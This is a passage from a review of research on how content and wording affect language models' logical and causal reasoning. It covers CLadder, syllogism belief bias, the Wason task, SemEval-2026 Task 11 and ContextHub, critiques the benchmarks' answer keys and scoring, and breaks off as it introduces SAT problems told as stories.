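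On CounterBench, a newer benchmark of counterfactual questions with abstract names, every GPT model that Clarke and colleagues tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%. They conclude that performance on CLadder doesn't carry over. But when models this capable score so close to chance, there may be a problem with the prompt or the answer key.

Wording can matter a great deal on a single question even when average scores for different kinds of content agree. Clarke and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 two association questions 100 times each. The questions were nearly identical apart from their variable names, but GPT-5.2 got one right every time and the other only 8% of the time. After they deleted "hard" from "hard-working" in the question it had always got right, almost all its answers were wrong.

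### Replacing the names with X1 and X2

Yu and Zhou tested the effect of names directly by replacing those in existing CLadder questions with placeholders such as X1 and X2. The models had to answer yes or no without writing out their reasoning. On intervention questions, five small open models averaged 61.8% with the original names and 54.2% with placeholders, a rewording gap of −7.6 points. The gap averaged −6.7 points for nine larger models. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models rely on remembered associations, such as that between smoking and cancer.

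The questions they print cast doubt on this. They took their sample from the subset they call commonsensical, but one question is the sister question, another is about drugs and freckles, and a third asks whether drinking coffee makes an alarm ring. Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered yes to the coffee question with full confidence, though nothing in its training could have taught it that coffee sets off alarms. It must have used the numbers, which gave the alarm a 42% chance of ringing without coffee and 66% with it.

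The placeholder version of the coffee question is also garbled, because the program replaced "drinking" with X2 but left "drink" alone. The premise is therefore about people who drink coffee, while the question is about "X2 coffee". A wrong answer is hardly evidence that a model lacks causal reasoning. Yu and Zhou acknowledge some ungrammatical phrases but argue that they can't explain the overall pattern, partly because placeholders made almost no difference in the invented-word stories. But an invented word like "gwet" has no verb forms for the program to miss, so replacing it wouldn't create this mismatch. The small models were also already near chance on those stories, so their accuracy couldn't fall much further.

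Some evidence does suggest a real content effect, though. The same small models did better on intervention questions with real names than with invented words, and neither version contained damaged text. The change in score also varied by subject, from a loss of 21.3 points for stories about vaccines to a gain of 8.8 for stories about water. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 3.2 points, which fits the simple model of the score, in which beliefs matter most when reasoning often fails.

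In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested eight open models on 80 contrary CLadder items. The models gave the right yes/no answer between 35% and 53% of the time, while a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the answer from a model's internal activity, was right at least 97% of the time. Ding and Zhang infer that the models represent the answer that the evidence supports but fall back on common sense when they reply. The scores alone don't establish that the models fall back on common sense. Ding and Zhang describe the items as worlds where, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer, and a model that always followed common sense about smoking would get nearly all such items wrong, not half. Scores near 50% could come from guessing or, if many items resemble the sister question, from a habit of answering no.

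### Stories told backwards, and stories that contradict experience

CLadder's templates list each cause and effect in a separate sentence. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used short stories that read more like ordinary prose. The researchers had a language model propose events, linked them into a chain in which each causes the next, and had the model write a story around it. Some of the researchers, who hadn't seen the chains, recovered the right order from 98 of 100 stories. The models under test had to judge whether one event in a story caused another.

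Some stories told the events in causal order and others told them backwards. A backwards story might open with a charity fundraiser, then say that a successful wine tasting made it possible and that an art exhibition led to the wine tasting. GPT-4o did very well on stories in causal order. On backwards stories its accuracy fell, and it fell further as the chains got longer, because it tended to treat whatever came earlier in the text as the cause. Neither step-by-step prompting nor worked examples helped much. This failure doesn't depend on beliefs about the events, so a retelling can make a problem harder just by changing the order of its sentences.

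Other stories contradicted world knowledge. In one, a woman's stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes her unusually cheerful, and her cheerfulness improves her thinking. A model asked whether the stressful job led to more happiness should answer yes, because it does in the story.

Yamin and colleagues repeated the test with causal chains from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims taken from web pages and Wikipedia. They asked the model which effects it would find atypical, and compared 100 stories containing such effects with 100 that didn't. A model wrote some of the stories from scratch and assembled others from real sentences. The table gives accuracy on individual pairs of events:

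| Stories | Fits world knowledge? | Direct question | Step-by-step prompt | Extract the chain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | Yes | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by a model | No | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Real sentences | Yes | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Real sentences | No | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

Conflict with world knowledge lowered scores on direct questions by more than 30 points, far more than any difference between CLadder's content types. One likely reason is that the answer suggested by world knowledge is consistently wrong here, but sometimes right in CLadder's contrary stories. In the simple model, congruent and incongruent scores add up to 1 + r, so r would be 0.67 for the model-written stories and 0.43 for the real sentences.

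Those values may be too low, because the stories in the two groups are not matched pairs. A model is more likely to label an effect atypical if it runs through several steps, as when streambank erosion leads to higher prices, one of the atypical effects in the data. The conflicting questions may therefore also involve longer chains of reasoning. In the stories made of real sentences, the links come from unrelated documents. One story joins a sentence about tired workers in mines and factories to a sentence about accidents as a leading cause of injury among people aged 1 to 34. The two sentences refer to different accidents, so a reader who doesn't connect them hasn't obviously made a mistake.

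The difference nearly vanished when Yamin and colleagues had GPT-4o write out the whole chain of events and then took the answer from that chain without consulting the model again. This suggests that GPT-4o could find the causal order in the text but didn't use it when asked directly. The method also makes the question easier, because every pair of events in a single chain has a cause and an effect, so the model can no longer answer that two events are unconnected. In the backwards stories, the improvement disappeared when the model answered from both the story and its own chain.

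### Causal claims in real documents

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) starts from existing documents, whereas all the stories above started from graphs. The researchers collected 292 academic papers that included a causal diagram, removed the diagram and explicit descriptions of it, and had models reconstruct it from the remaining text. The texts average about 40,000 characters, and the diagrams average 25 events and 37 links. Many of the papers are about the environment, engineering or business.

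Claude Opus 4.5 did best of ten models, with an average F1 of 0.535 out of 1. GPT 5.2 scored 0.510 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.295. Opus's precision on causal links was 0.85 and its recall was 0.31. It mostly proposed links that the text or the diagram supported, but it missed most of the links in the diagram. The models still did poorly when the researchers supplied the events and the models only had to connect them.

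Some of the missing links may not be recoverable, because only 87.7% of the events in the diagrams appear in the text. If the omissions were random, about 77% of links would have both ends mentioned (0.877 × 0.877). A diagram also reflects its authors' choices about what to include, and another expert could draw a different one from the same paper. Scoring the answers takes judgment too, since a model may use different words for the same event. Saklad and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek v3.2, to score the answers, and its scores correlated well with those of three alternative judges.

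Real documents are useful because they contain difficulties that a story generator leaves out. Causal claims are pages apart, the names for things change, and many claims are only implied. But without a formal version of each problem, the rewording gap can't be calculated. A low score could come from the length of the text, faulty causal reasoning or disagreement with the diagram. Saklad and colleagues report that scores fall as texts become less explicit, but the less explicit papers may also differ in other ways.

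World knowledge also has a different role in this test. Saklad and colleagues illustrate implicit causation with athletes who spend extra time training, seem to have better attitudes and then beat expectations in competition. They expect a reader to infer that practice improves both confidence and performance, and that confidence improves performance. The same sentences would also fit a story in which better attitudes made the athletes train more. Readers have to choose between these interpretations using what they know about athletes, so replacing the events with invented words would leave no single correct answer.

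## Syllogisms and card puzzles with believable and unbelievable content

Researchers now commonly give language models two tests that psychologists devised for people: a puzzle about four cards and short arguments called syllogisms.

### Wason's four cards

In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1968, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to name the cards you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

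The answer is D and 7, because a D with a number other than 3 on its back would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D on its back. The 3 doesn't need checking, because the rule allows other letters to have a 3 too. Most of Wason's participants chose D, but they were much more likely to choose 3 than 7, as Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues recount in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). In a later study they cite, even mathematics students and academic mathematicians were right less than half the time.

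In a familiar version of the puzzle, each card stands for a person, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Many more people solve this version, choosing beer and 16, which correspond to D and 7.

Psychologists disagree about why the familiar rule helps. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak (1985) argued that people learn general patterns for reasoning about permissions, while Leda Cosmides (1989) argued that humans evolved a special ability to reason about social exchange. But the drinking version may also be a different task, because solvers take the rule as given and look for people who break it, whereas in the letters-and-numbers version they test whether the rule is true. The better scores on the drinking version therefore don't prove that familiar wording helps.

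### Belief bias in syllogisms

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, using statements such as "all A are B" or "some A are not B". It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Lampinen and colleagues use an example like this one:

> Every student reads. Some readers write essays. So some students write essays.

Many people accept this argument, but it is invalid, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. If the second premise is changed to "some people who read are professors" and the conclusion to "some students are professors", far fewer people accept it. The logic is the same, but the conclusion is harder to believe.

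Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard documented this belief bias in 1983. Their participants accepted about 90% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. They also rejected some valid arguments because the conclusion was unbelievable, though this effect was weaker.

Syllogisms test the effect of content more cleanly than Wason's cards because the task doesn't change with the subject. An argument may be about students or professors, but the task is still to decide whether the conclusion follows.

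### Language models from 2022 and 2023

The first version of Lampinen and colleagues' study, from 2022, tested only language models. A later version added nearly a thousand people and compared them with five models: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. All five are now long out of date. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the possible answers, and none of the models wrote out any reasoning.

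The easiest of the three tasks was completing a comparison. Some items were consistent with world knowledge ("If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are…"), some violated it by making puddles bigger than seas, and some used nonsense words such as "vuffs" and "feps". People and models did well on all three types, and their scores on consistent and violating items did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

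Syllogisms were harder, and here people and all five models did better when a conclusion's believability supported the right answer, mostly because they accepted believable conclusions whether or not those conclusions followed from the premises. People, GPT-3.5 and the two larger PaLM 2 models were better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 judged arguments mostly by their content.

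GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla also strongly tended to call arguments with nonsense words valid, regardless of the logic. Nonsense words remove the influence of belief, but they are not always a neutral baseline, because a model may default to one answer instead.

For the card puzzle, participants had to choose exactly two cards, so random guessing would be right one time in six. Overall, people did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules (for example, that passengers traveling outside the US must have shown a passport) but not on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people and also did better on realistic rules, although for two of the five models the difference was only marginally significant.

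People tended to mistakenly choose the two cards that the rule mentions, like D and 3 in Wason's version. The models made this mistake less often, but they more often chose a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply. People and models can therefore have similar accuracy while answering in different ways.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that content effects may have a more general explanation than an evolved ability for social reasoning, since models trained only to predict text show them too. The models may have reproduced human mistakes, or they may have learned to predict believable statements because most text contains them. The models' results are weak evidence against Cosmides, though, because if people do have an evolved ability to spot rule-breakers, their writing would reflect it and a model could learn the pattern from that writing.

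### How to calculate a content effect

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten open models on syllogisms about familiar categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. Each argument is valid or invalid and has a true or false conclusion, which gives four combinations. For each combination, the table shows an example and the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, when it answered directly and when it reasoned step by step first.

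| Cell | Example | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, unbelievable | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, believable | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | 67.5% | 86.7% |
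| Invalid, unbelievable | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | 98.0% | 100.0% |

Belief supports the right answer when an argument is valid and believable or invalid and unbelievable. To calculate the content effect, take the advantage that belief gives on valid arguments and the advantage it gives on invalid ones, and average the two. For the direct answers:

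- Valid arguments: 100.0 − 60.9 = 39.1 points
- Invalid arguments: 98.0 − 67.5 = 30.5 points
- Content effect: (39.1 + 30.5) / 2 = 34.8 points

The average accuracy over the four cells is 81.6%, but this doesn't show the content effect, because a model that scored 81.6% in every cell would have the same average and a content effect of zero.

Comparing believable with unbelievable arguments wouldn't reveal much either. Qwen2.5-32B averages 83.8% on the believable ones and 79.5% on the unbelievable ones, a difference of only 4.3 points, because each average combines a cell where belief helps with one where it hurts. Much the same happens within CLadder's contrary stories.

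### Validity and truth inside the models

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked inside the models for the cause of the effect. A language model processes text in layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over the arguments that a model labeled valid, then subtracted the average for those it labeled invalid, which gave them a direction from "invalid" to "valid". They obtained a direction from "false" to "true" in the same way, by asking the model whether single statements were true.

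The two directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between about 0.5 and 0.6 in the two models that the paper examines most closely. The validity direction had a similarity of only about 0.1 with a direction for whether one category is broader than another, and a slightly negative similarity with a direction for whether a request is harmless.

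The researchers then tried steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activity or subtracting it while the model runs. In nine of the ten models, they found at least one layer where steering with the direction from one task reversed more than three quarters of the answers in the other. For example, adding the "true" direction could make a model call an invalid argument valid.

Models whose two directions were more alike tended to have larger content effects. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with an increase of about 5.6 points in the content effect (95% confidence interval 1 to 10 points). Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that the models conflate validity with truth. They suspect this comes from the training text, in which most valid arguments also have true premises.

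Another explanation is that both directions partly represent approval. When a model answers "valid" or "true", it endorses what it has just read, and steering worked best in late layers, near the point where the model produces its answer. The control tasks don't rule this out, because calling a category "broader" or a request "harmless" isn't an endorsement in the same sense. A task such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical would be a better control. The link with the size of the content effect is harder to explain this way, but the strength of that link is uncertain because the confidence interval is wide.

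Steering can also reduce the content effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the average activity of Qwen2.5-32B while it judged validity, subtracted the average while it judged truth, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activity at one layer. The content effect fell from 34.8 points to 7.2. They picked the layer by comparing results across layers, so this reduction is close to a best case.

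Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 81.6% to 82.2%. If this is again an average over the four cells, accuracy must have fallen from 99% to about 86% where belief supports the right answer, and risen from 64% to about 79% where it doesn't. In the simple model of the score, steering would make guesses depend less on belief but leave the rate of successful reasoning, r, almost unchanged, at 0.63 before and 0.64 after.

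Marco Valentino and colleagues (2026) also use steering to correct content effects. According to Bertolazzi and colleagues, Valentino's team derives its steering directions by contrasting a model's activity when it answers correctly with its activity when content biases the answer. This method doesn't depend on a theory of how the model represents truth.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Reasoning before answering reduced the content effect in most of the ten models Bertolazzi and colleagues tested. The average effect fell from 23.4 points to 5.3. The effect fell from 41.8 points to 14.7 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 21.3 to 1.7 in Qwen3-14B, but stayed at about 6 in Qwen3-32B.

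Most of this reduction is what we would expect if the models simply made fewer mistakes. Average accuracy rose from 83.4% to 94.9%, so the error rate fell by more than two thirds. With the four cells weighted equally, 76% of the errors that remained after step-by-step reasoning were on arguments where belief supports the wrong answer, compared with 85% of the errors in the direct answers.

In Qwen2.5-32B, for example, step-by-step reasoning raises r from 0.63 to 0.89, while g, the chance that a guess is right when belief supports the right answer, falls only from 0.97 to 0.94. Reasoning therefore seems to work differently from steering, because the model guesses less often, but its guesses still follow belief.

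The internal measurements fit this account, since the similarity between the validity and truth directions did not differ significantly when the models reasoned step by step. A model that reasons well on these short arguments might therefore show a content effect again on problems hard enough to make its reasoning fail.

### A competition to remove the effect

In 2026, SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language technology, included a task on judging the validity of syllogisms regardless of their content. The 960 training items are split almost evenly among the four combinations of validity and believability, and the English test has 191 items. Three of the four subtasks add irrelevant premises, eleven more languages, or both.

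At least nine of the 35 entries in the basic English subtask reached 100% accuracy with no content effect. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrites each argument in a standard form such as "All B are A. All C are A. All C are B", and an ordinary program looks up whether that form is valid. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also got a perfect score, using a table of the 24 valid forms. These systems turn the everyday version back into a formal one, so the language model has to read the argument but not judge its validity.

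Training can also work. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on syllogisms generated by rules and penalized them when plausibility influenced their answers. Their system had perfect scores in two subtasks, one with irrelevant premises and one with more languages. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms that used abstract placeholders instead of real things, and it reached 96.3% in the basic subtask.

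In Muhamad and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash did nearly as well when it judged the English arguments itself. It was right 98.4% of the time, with a content effect of 2.1 points by the competition's measure. In an earlier trial by the same team, accuracy on unconverted arguments was 92.1% and the content effect was 10.6 points, so the outcome may depend heavily on the prompt or setup.

### Problems with the competition's score

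Even a measured content effect of 2.1 points may be due to chance. SemEval's measure averages the absolute values of four differences in accuracy between cells, so random differences never cancel out. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, derive a formula for the measure's average value when a system has no bias. For an unbiased system with 98.4% accuracy on a test of this size, it gives about 2.0 points. They also found that only four entries in the English subtask had content effects significantly different from those of an unbiased system.

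The ranking depends on this measure through the formula

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

which penalizes even very small effects. One entry got a single item wrong out of 191. That gave it a content effect of 1.06 points and lowered its score from 100 to 57.7. Another entry got four items wrong, apparently one in each cell, and scored 95.8.

SemEval's measure also includes differences in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, which needn't have anything to do with belief. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) tested a system in which a language model translates each argument into logic and a solver judges it. On valid arguments, its accuracy was 50.5% for believable ones and 53.9% for unbelievable ones. On invalid arguments, the figures were 98.0% and 97.2%. The system's content effect was 26.3 points by SemEval's measure but −2.1 points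 by Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula, so belief made almost no difference. Its main problem was calling too many valid arguments invalid.

Some answers in the answer key are also doubtful. Kartáč and colleagues examined 21 training items on which their system disagreed with the key and found that the key was wrong on ten. They found no such errors in the test set, but some of its items are ambiguous.

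One of these arguments may have made Gemini look biased. Its premises are that no bikes are cars and that all bikes are vehicles, and its conclusion is that some vehicles are bikes. Gemini called it valid, but the answer key lists it as invalid, and Muhamad and colleagues attribute Gemini's answer to the conclusion's plausibility. However, the competition uses Aristotle's logic, in which "all bikes are vehicles" implies that bikes exist, so the conclusion follows. The argument's only fault is that it isn't a proper syllogism, because it doesn't need the premise that no bikes are cars.

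### Content that survives translation into logic

Writing an argument in formal notation doesn't necessarily remove its content. Kartáč and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-4B translate arguments into logical formulas, with ordinary words as category names. When a theorem prover judged the formulas, accuracy was 95.8% and the competition's measure of the content effect was 2.3 points. When the language model judged them itself, accuracy was 79.2% and the measure was 20.2 points, both worse than when it judged the original sentences (84.2% and 14.7 points). The formulas still contained familiar words that could have influenced the model, but the measure also counts a preference for one answer, so we can't tell how much of this is due to belief.

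Content may also affect the translation. Akinfaderin and Diallo used their solver to settle close votes among five combinations of model and prompt, and it wrongly overruled the majority 11 times. Each time, the solver rejected a valid argument because the language model had mistranslated it. Eight of the 11 arguments were unbelievable. If believable and unbelievable arguments were equally likely to cause such errors, at least eight of the 11 would be unbelievable about 11% of the time. The wording may also have contributed. One of the eight begins "There are no humans that are not made of glass", and the model missed the double negative and translated it as "No humans are made of glass".

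## Propositional logic in eleven subject areas

ContextHub, a benchmark that Hua and colleagues released in 2024, compares models' scores on propositional logic problems written with letters and on the same problems written as everyday stories. A syllogism has only two premises, but a ContextHub problem can have more than a dozen rules, so the benchmark can also show how the gap between the two scores changes as the logic gets harder. The main finding was that larger models tended to do better on the formal version and smaller ones on the everyday version. All the models tested are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current models.

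### From template to story

A program called DyVal generates the formal problems, or templates, as trees. Simple statements are at the bottom, rules combine them into new statements, and the last rule leads to a single statement at the top. Deeper trees make harder problems, and the depth ranges from two at level 1 to five at level 4. In "deductive" problems, the solver gets the truth values of the bottom statements and works up. In "abductive" problems, the solver gets the truth value of the top statement and works back to one at the bottom. The answer is True, False, or N/A if the facts don't settle the matter.

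Level 1 has 16 templates and each of the other levels has 80, which makes 256. Every template has five versions with random letter strings and five in each of eleven subject areas from Wikipedia, such as health, religion and technology. That comes to 15,360 items. (The paper gives a total of 18,240, which doesn't fit its own template counts.)

Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote the stories and ran the automatic checks for common sense, coherence and tautology. Five reviewers with PhDs then read samples in four rounds, and after each round the team discussed how to improve its prompts. Hua and colleagues report that, in a final sample of 220 stories per level, all the stories at levels 1 to 3 and 96% at level 4 matched their templates. Between 93% and 96% passed a separate check on facts.

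### What "can be determined" about erosion

In the item about uplift, erosion and mountains, the question changes along with the content. In the formal version, the task is to find the value of "caunc", which is False. This corresponds to the conclusion that powerful erosion has not shaped the land. But the everyday question is "can it be determined if powerful erosional forces have shaped the land?", and the literal answer is yes. A model that replies "yes" may have reasoned correctly, or it may believe that erosion did shape the land. A reply of "no" could mean that there was no such erosion or that nobody can tell. Telling the model to answer True, False or N/A would help, but "True" could still mean "true, it can be determined". The everyday wording also suggests that the answer might be N/A, which the formal wording does not.

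All four abductive stories in the paper's appendix end with a question about what can be determined. In two of the four deductive stories, the question is whether "we" can say or conclude something, and "no" would be a natural answer both when the statement is false and when the facts leave it open. The stories are therefore not quite matched to the formal problems, and a model could score lower on them because of the final question even if it handled the content correctly.

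### Larger models improved mainly on the letters

Hua and colleagues score each model by averaging its F1 scores for True, False and N/A. Random guessing scores about 33 out of 100. The table covers deductive problems, and its everyday scores are averages over the nine subjects the paper gives figures for. The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Level 1, formal | Level 1, everyday | Level 4, formal | Level 4, everyday |
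|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 34 | 36 | 30 | 34 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 73 | 62 | 51 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 85 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 75 | 55 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100 | 80 | 77 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 82 | 84 | 46 |

GPT-4o scored 18 points higher on the formal version at level 1 and 38 points higher at level 4. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on the everyday version at both levels. Model size doesn't perfectly predict which version a model does better on, since Qwen1.5-7B scored higher on the formal version at level 1. The smallest model scored too close to chance for its gap to mean much.

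Llama 3.1 8B averaged slightly higher than GPT-4o on the everyday stories at all four levels, although GPT-4o scored far higher when the same logic was written in letters. At level 4, even Qwen1.5-7B beat GPT-4o in all nine subjects. World knowledge doesn't explain this well, because GPT-4o presumably had at least as much of it about health or religion as a model with 7 billion parameters. It seems more likely that something in the stories, or in how they were scored, penalised careful reasoning.

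### Stories with a missing step

Three of the eight stories in the appendix have lost something that their answers depend on.

One is about Sue's exercise routine and asks whether she had a productive training session. The template gives the fact that she did wall sits and four rules that connect it to the conclusion. If she did wall sits, she exercised her quads and hamstrings. Together with leg training, that means an effective lower body workout, which means a comprehensive workout, which means a productive session. The story includes these rules but leaves out the fact that Sue did wall sits. The other rules don't lead to the conclusion either, so the strict answer is N/A, while the template's answer is True. A reader who knows that squats and lunges also work the quads would probably say yes and be marked correct.

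Another story is about Sophie, a gymnast who is not considering withdrawing from competitions. Under the template, the solver should be able to infer from this that her balance beam is set up properly. But Claude left out the rule about when she would consider withdrawing, so the solver can't infer anything about the beam.

The third is about Bayesian statistics. Its last rule should end with an improved estimate of the parameters. Claude changed this to having enough information to update the distribution, but the solver is still given only the fact that there is no improved estimate. The rule's ending no longer matches the fact, so the correct answer changes from True to N/A here too.

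A fourth story, about an opera, reverses two statements from its template but happens to keep the same answer.

The reviewers' figures of 96% to 100% are hard to reconcile with the eight printed examples. Eight is a small number and the examples aren't a random sample, but researchers don't usually choose their worst items to print. Still, answer drift is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For drift alone to lower GPT-4o's level 4 score from 84 to 46, about 45% of the stories would need to have drifted, even if the model lost the point on every one of them.

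Drift may also account for some of what Hua and colleagues call laziness. They sorted 970 of GPT-4o's errors on the two easiest levels into four types:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| "Laziness and shallow thinking", often an answer of N/A | 37% |
| Failure to get from "if P, then Q" to "if not Q, then not P" | 25% |
| Failure on content that contradicts world knowledge | 25% |
| Misapplying a simple rule | 12% |

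N/A is the right answer for a story like the Bayesian one. Their example of the third type also has a problem. In it, warming oceans or large greenhouse gas emissions imply that global temperatures will rise, and the statement "global temperatures are not rising" is false. They give the correct conclusion as "humans are not emitting large amounts of greenhouse gases". But if that statement about temperatures is false, temperatures are rising, and nothing follows about emissions.

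### Subject areas and text length

Mathematics and philosophy were the hardest subjects overall, and stories about people were the easiest. On level 1 deductive problems, GPT-4o scored 67 in mathematics and 90 in technology. Hua and colleagues compared the categories in pairs with chi-square tests, which check whether a difference is larger than chance would normally produce. They found significant differences between subjects, and the letter strings were most likely to differ from other categories. But twelve categories make 66 pairs for each set of results, so about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

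Every subject uses the same 256 templates, so the mathematics and philosophy items can't require deeper logical structure than the others, although the paper suggests they do. Mathematical stories, such as the Bayesian one, may be harder to read, or Claude may have made more mistakes in writing them.

The stories are also longer than the formal problems. To test whether length affected scores, Hua and colleagues plotted four Qwen models' scores on all items shorter than a given length, raising the limit step by step. They found no consistent relationship. This is a fairly weak test, because each point includes all the shorter items, which would make a drop among the longest ones harder to see.

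### Training on letters and training on stories

Hua and colleagues also tested which version is better for training by fine-tuning three Qwen1.5 models and GPT-3.5 Turbo on either 1,280 formal items or 1,280 stories from all the subjects. Models trained on formal items did well on those but struggled with stories, more so at the harder levels. Models trained on stories improved on both, and GPT-3.5 Turbo became nearly perfect on everyday problems at levels 1 and 2. The variety of subjects did not explain the improvement, because GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well, and sometimes better, after training on stories from one subject.

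The 2024 preprint describes an exception at level 4, where the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly worse on stories after training on stories than after training on letters. Hua and colleagues suggest that when the logic is very complex, a model can find the pattern more easily without the content. Faulty stories could also explain the result, since a model trained on a story with a missing step learns to draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. The version published in 2025 doesn't discuss this exception.

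It is hard to tell how much logic any of these models learned, because the training and test items came from the same templates. A model trained on the 1,280 formal items had seen every formal item in the benchmark, including its formal test. A model trained on stories had seen each template about five times, always with the same answer. At level 1, which had 16 templates, it could do well just by recognizing the problems. It could also have learned which answers were marked correct for questions about what "can be determined", which would help with new stories but has little to do with logic.

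Later training studies suggest that the format of the problems only partly determines how well training transfers. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also reports strong results across many benchmarks from training on natural language. But in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a model improved on outside benchmarks after reinforcement learning on synthetic logic problems, in which it was rewarded for correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples, did not produce the same gain. The poor transfer from letters in ContextHub may therefore be partly due to the training method.

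### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

Nobody seems to have repeated ContextHub's comparison on the strongest models of 2026. The nearest thing to a replication is in the paper's 2025 version, where Hua and colleagues added the Llama 3.1 models. The pattern appears clearly within that family, but they tested the new models on the same stories, so any faults in the stories would affect those results too.

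Content still affected models' accuracy in propositional logic in 2025. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested 11 models on six datasets and found that accuracy was 14% lower on average when the content contradicted world knowledge than when it agreed. This comparison can't show whether stronger models do better on problems written with letters than on stories. The researchers also propose having a model flag conflicts with world knowledge before it reasons.

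Visual puzzles show a pattern similar to ContextHub's. In *VRIQ* (2026), 17 weaker models averaged 26.8% on abstract puzzles and 41.3% on natural ones, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.9% on abstract puzzles and 67.0% on natural ones. But Sol's lower score on natural puzzles depends on one of the five categories, figure rotation, where it scored 35.1% and other leading models scored between 74% and 80%. If Sol had matched them there, its natural average would have been about 75%, above its abstract score. GPT-5.5 also scored nearly the same on CLadder's ordinary and invented-word stories, which is further evidence against a general rule that strong models do better on abstract problems.

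Better evidence supports the narrower claim that some newer models lean towards the formal reading of a sentence. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) found perfect symbolic performance in some of the 14 models they tested, and wondered whether language models are becoming formal reasoners. According to *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026), larger Qwen models tend to switch from the traditional interpretation of syllogisms to the modern one, while Llama and Gemma models mostly keep the traditional one.

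*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested this tendency directly, using 200 arguments on which formal logic and everyday judgement sometimes disagree. For example, classical logic allows the step from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" to "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", but most people would reject it. The four reasoning models almost always accepted such arguments. They were nearly perfect where the formal and everyday answers agreed. Where the answers differed, ordinary models told to think step by step often came closer to everyday judgement than the reasoning models did, even when the two shared a base model. Telling the reasoning models to use common sense helped only partly, and two of them, both from OpenAI, then gave the formal answer about as often as the everyday one.

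A strong tendency to reason formally could produce ContextHub's pattern if the stories have gaps. A formal reader would notice that nobody mentioned wall sits and answer N/A, while a more casual reader would fill in the gap and match the answer key. The newer models might not answer N/A, though, since most of those that Ozeki and colleagues tested rarely chose "undetermined" even when they could.

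A new comparison would need corrected stories and the same question in both versions. It should also track each template separately, because average scores can hide large changes in individual results. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, changed words such as "or" and "not" in logic problems without changing the correct answer. On one dataset, Gemma 3 27B's score stayed between 81% and 82% throughout, while individual answers switched between right and wrong.

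## Satisfiability formulas told as stories

A satisfiability (SAT) problem is a list of conditions, and the question is whether they can all be true at once. Answering it can take a lot of trial and error, whereas the facts in a ContextHub problem lead step by step to a conclusion. Researchers have retold SAT problems as stories about cookies, restaurant orders and murder suspects, but they disagree about whether the stories make the problems harder.

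### A formula with three variables

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATQuest*, use a small example equivalent to this:

> (x1 or not x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or x3) and (x1 or x2) and (not x3)

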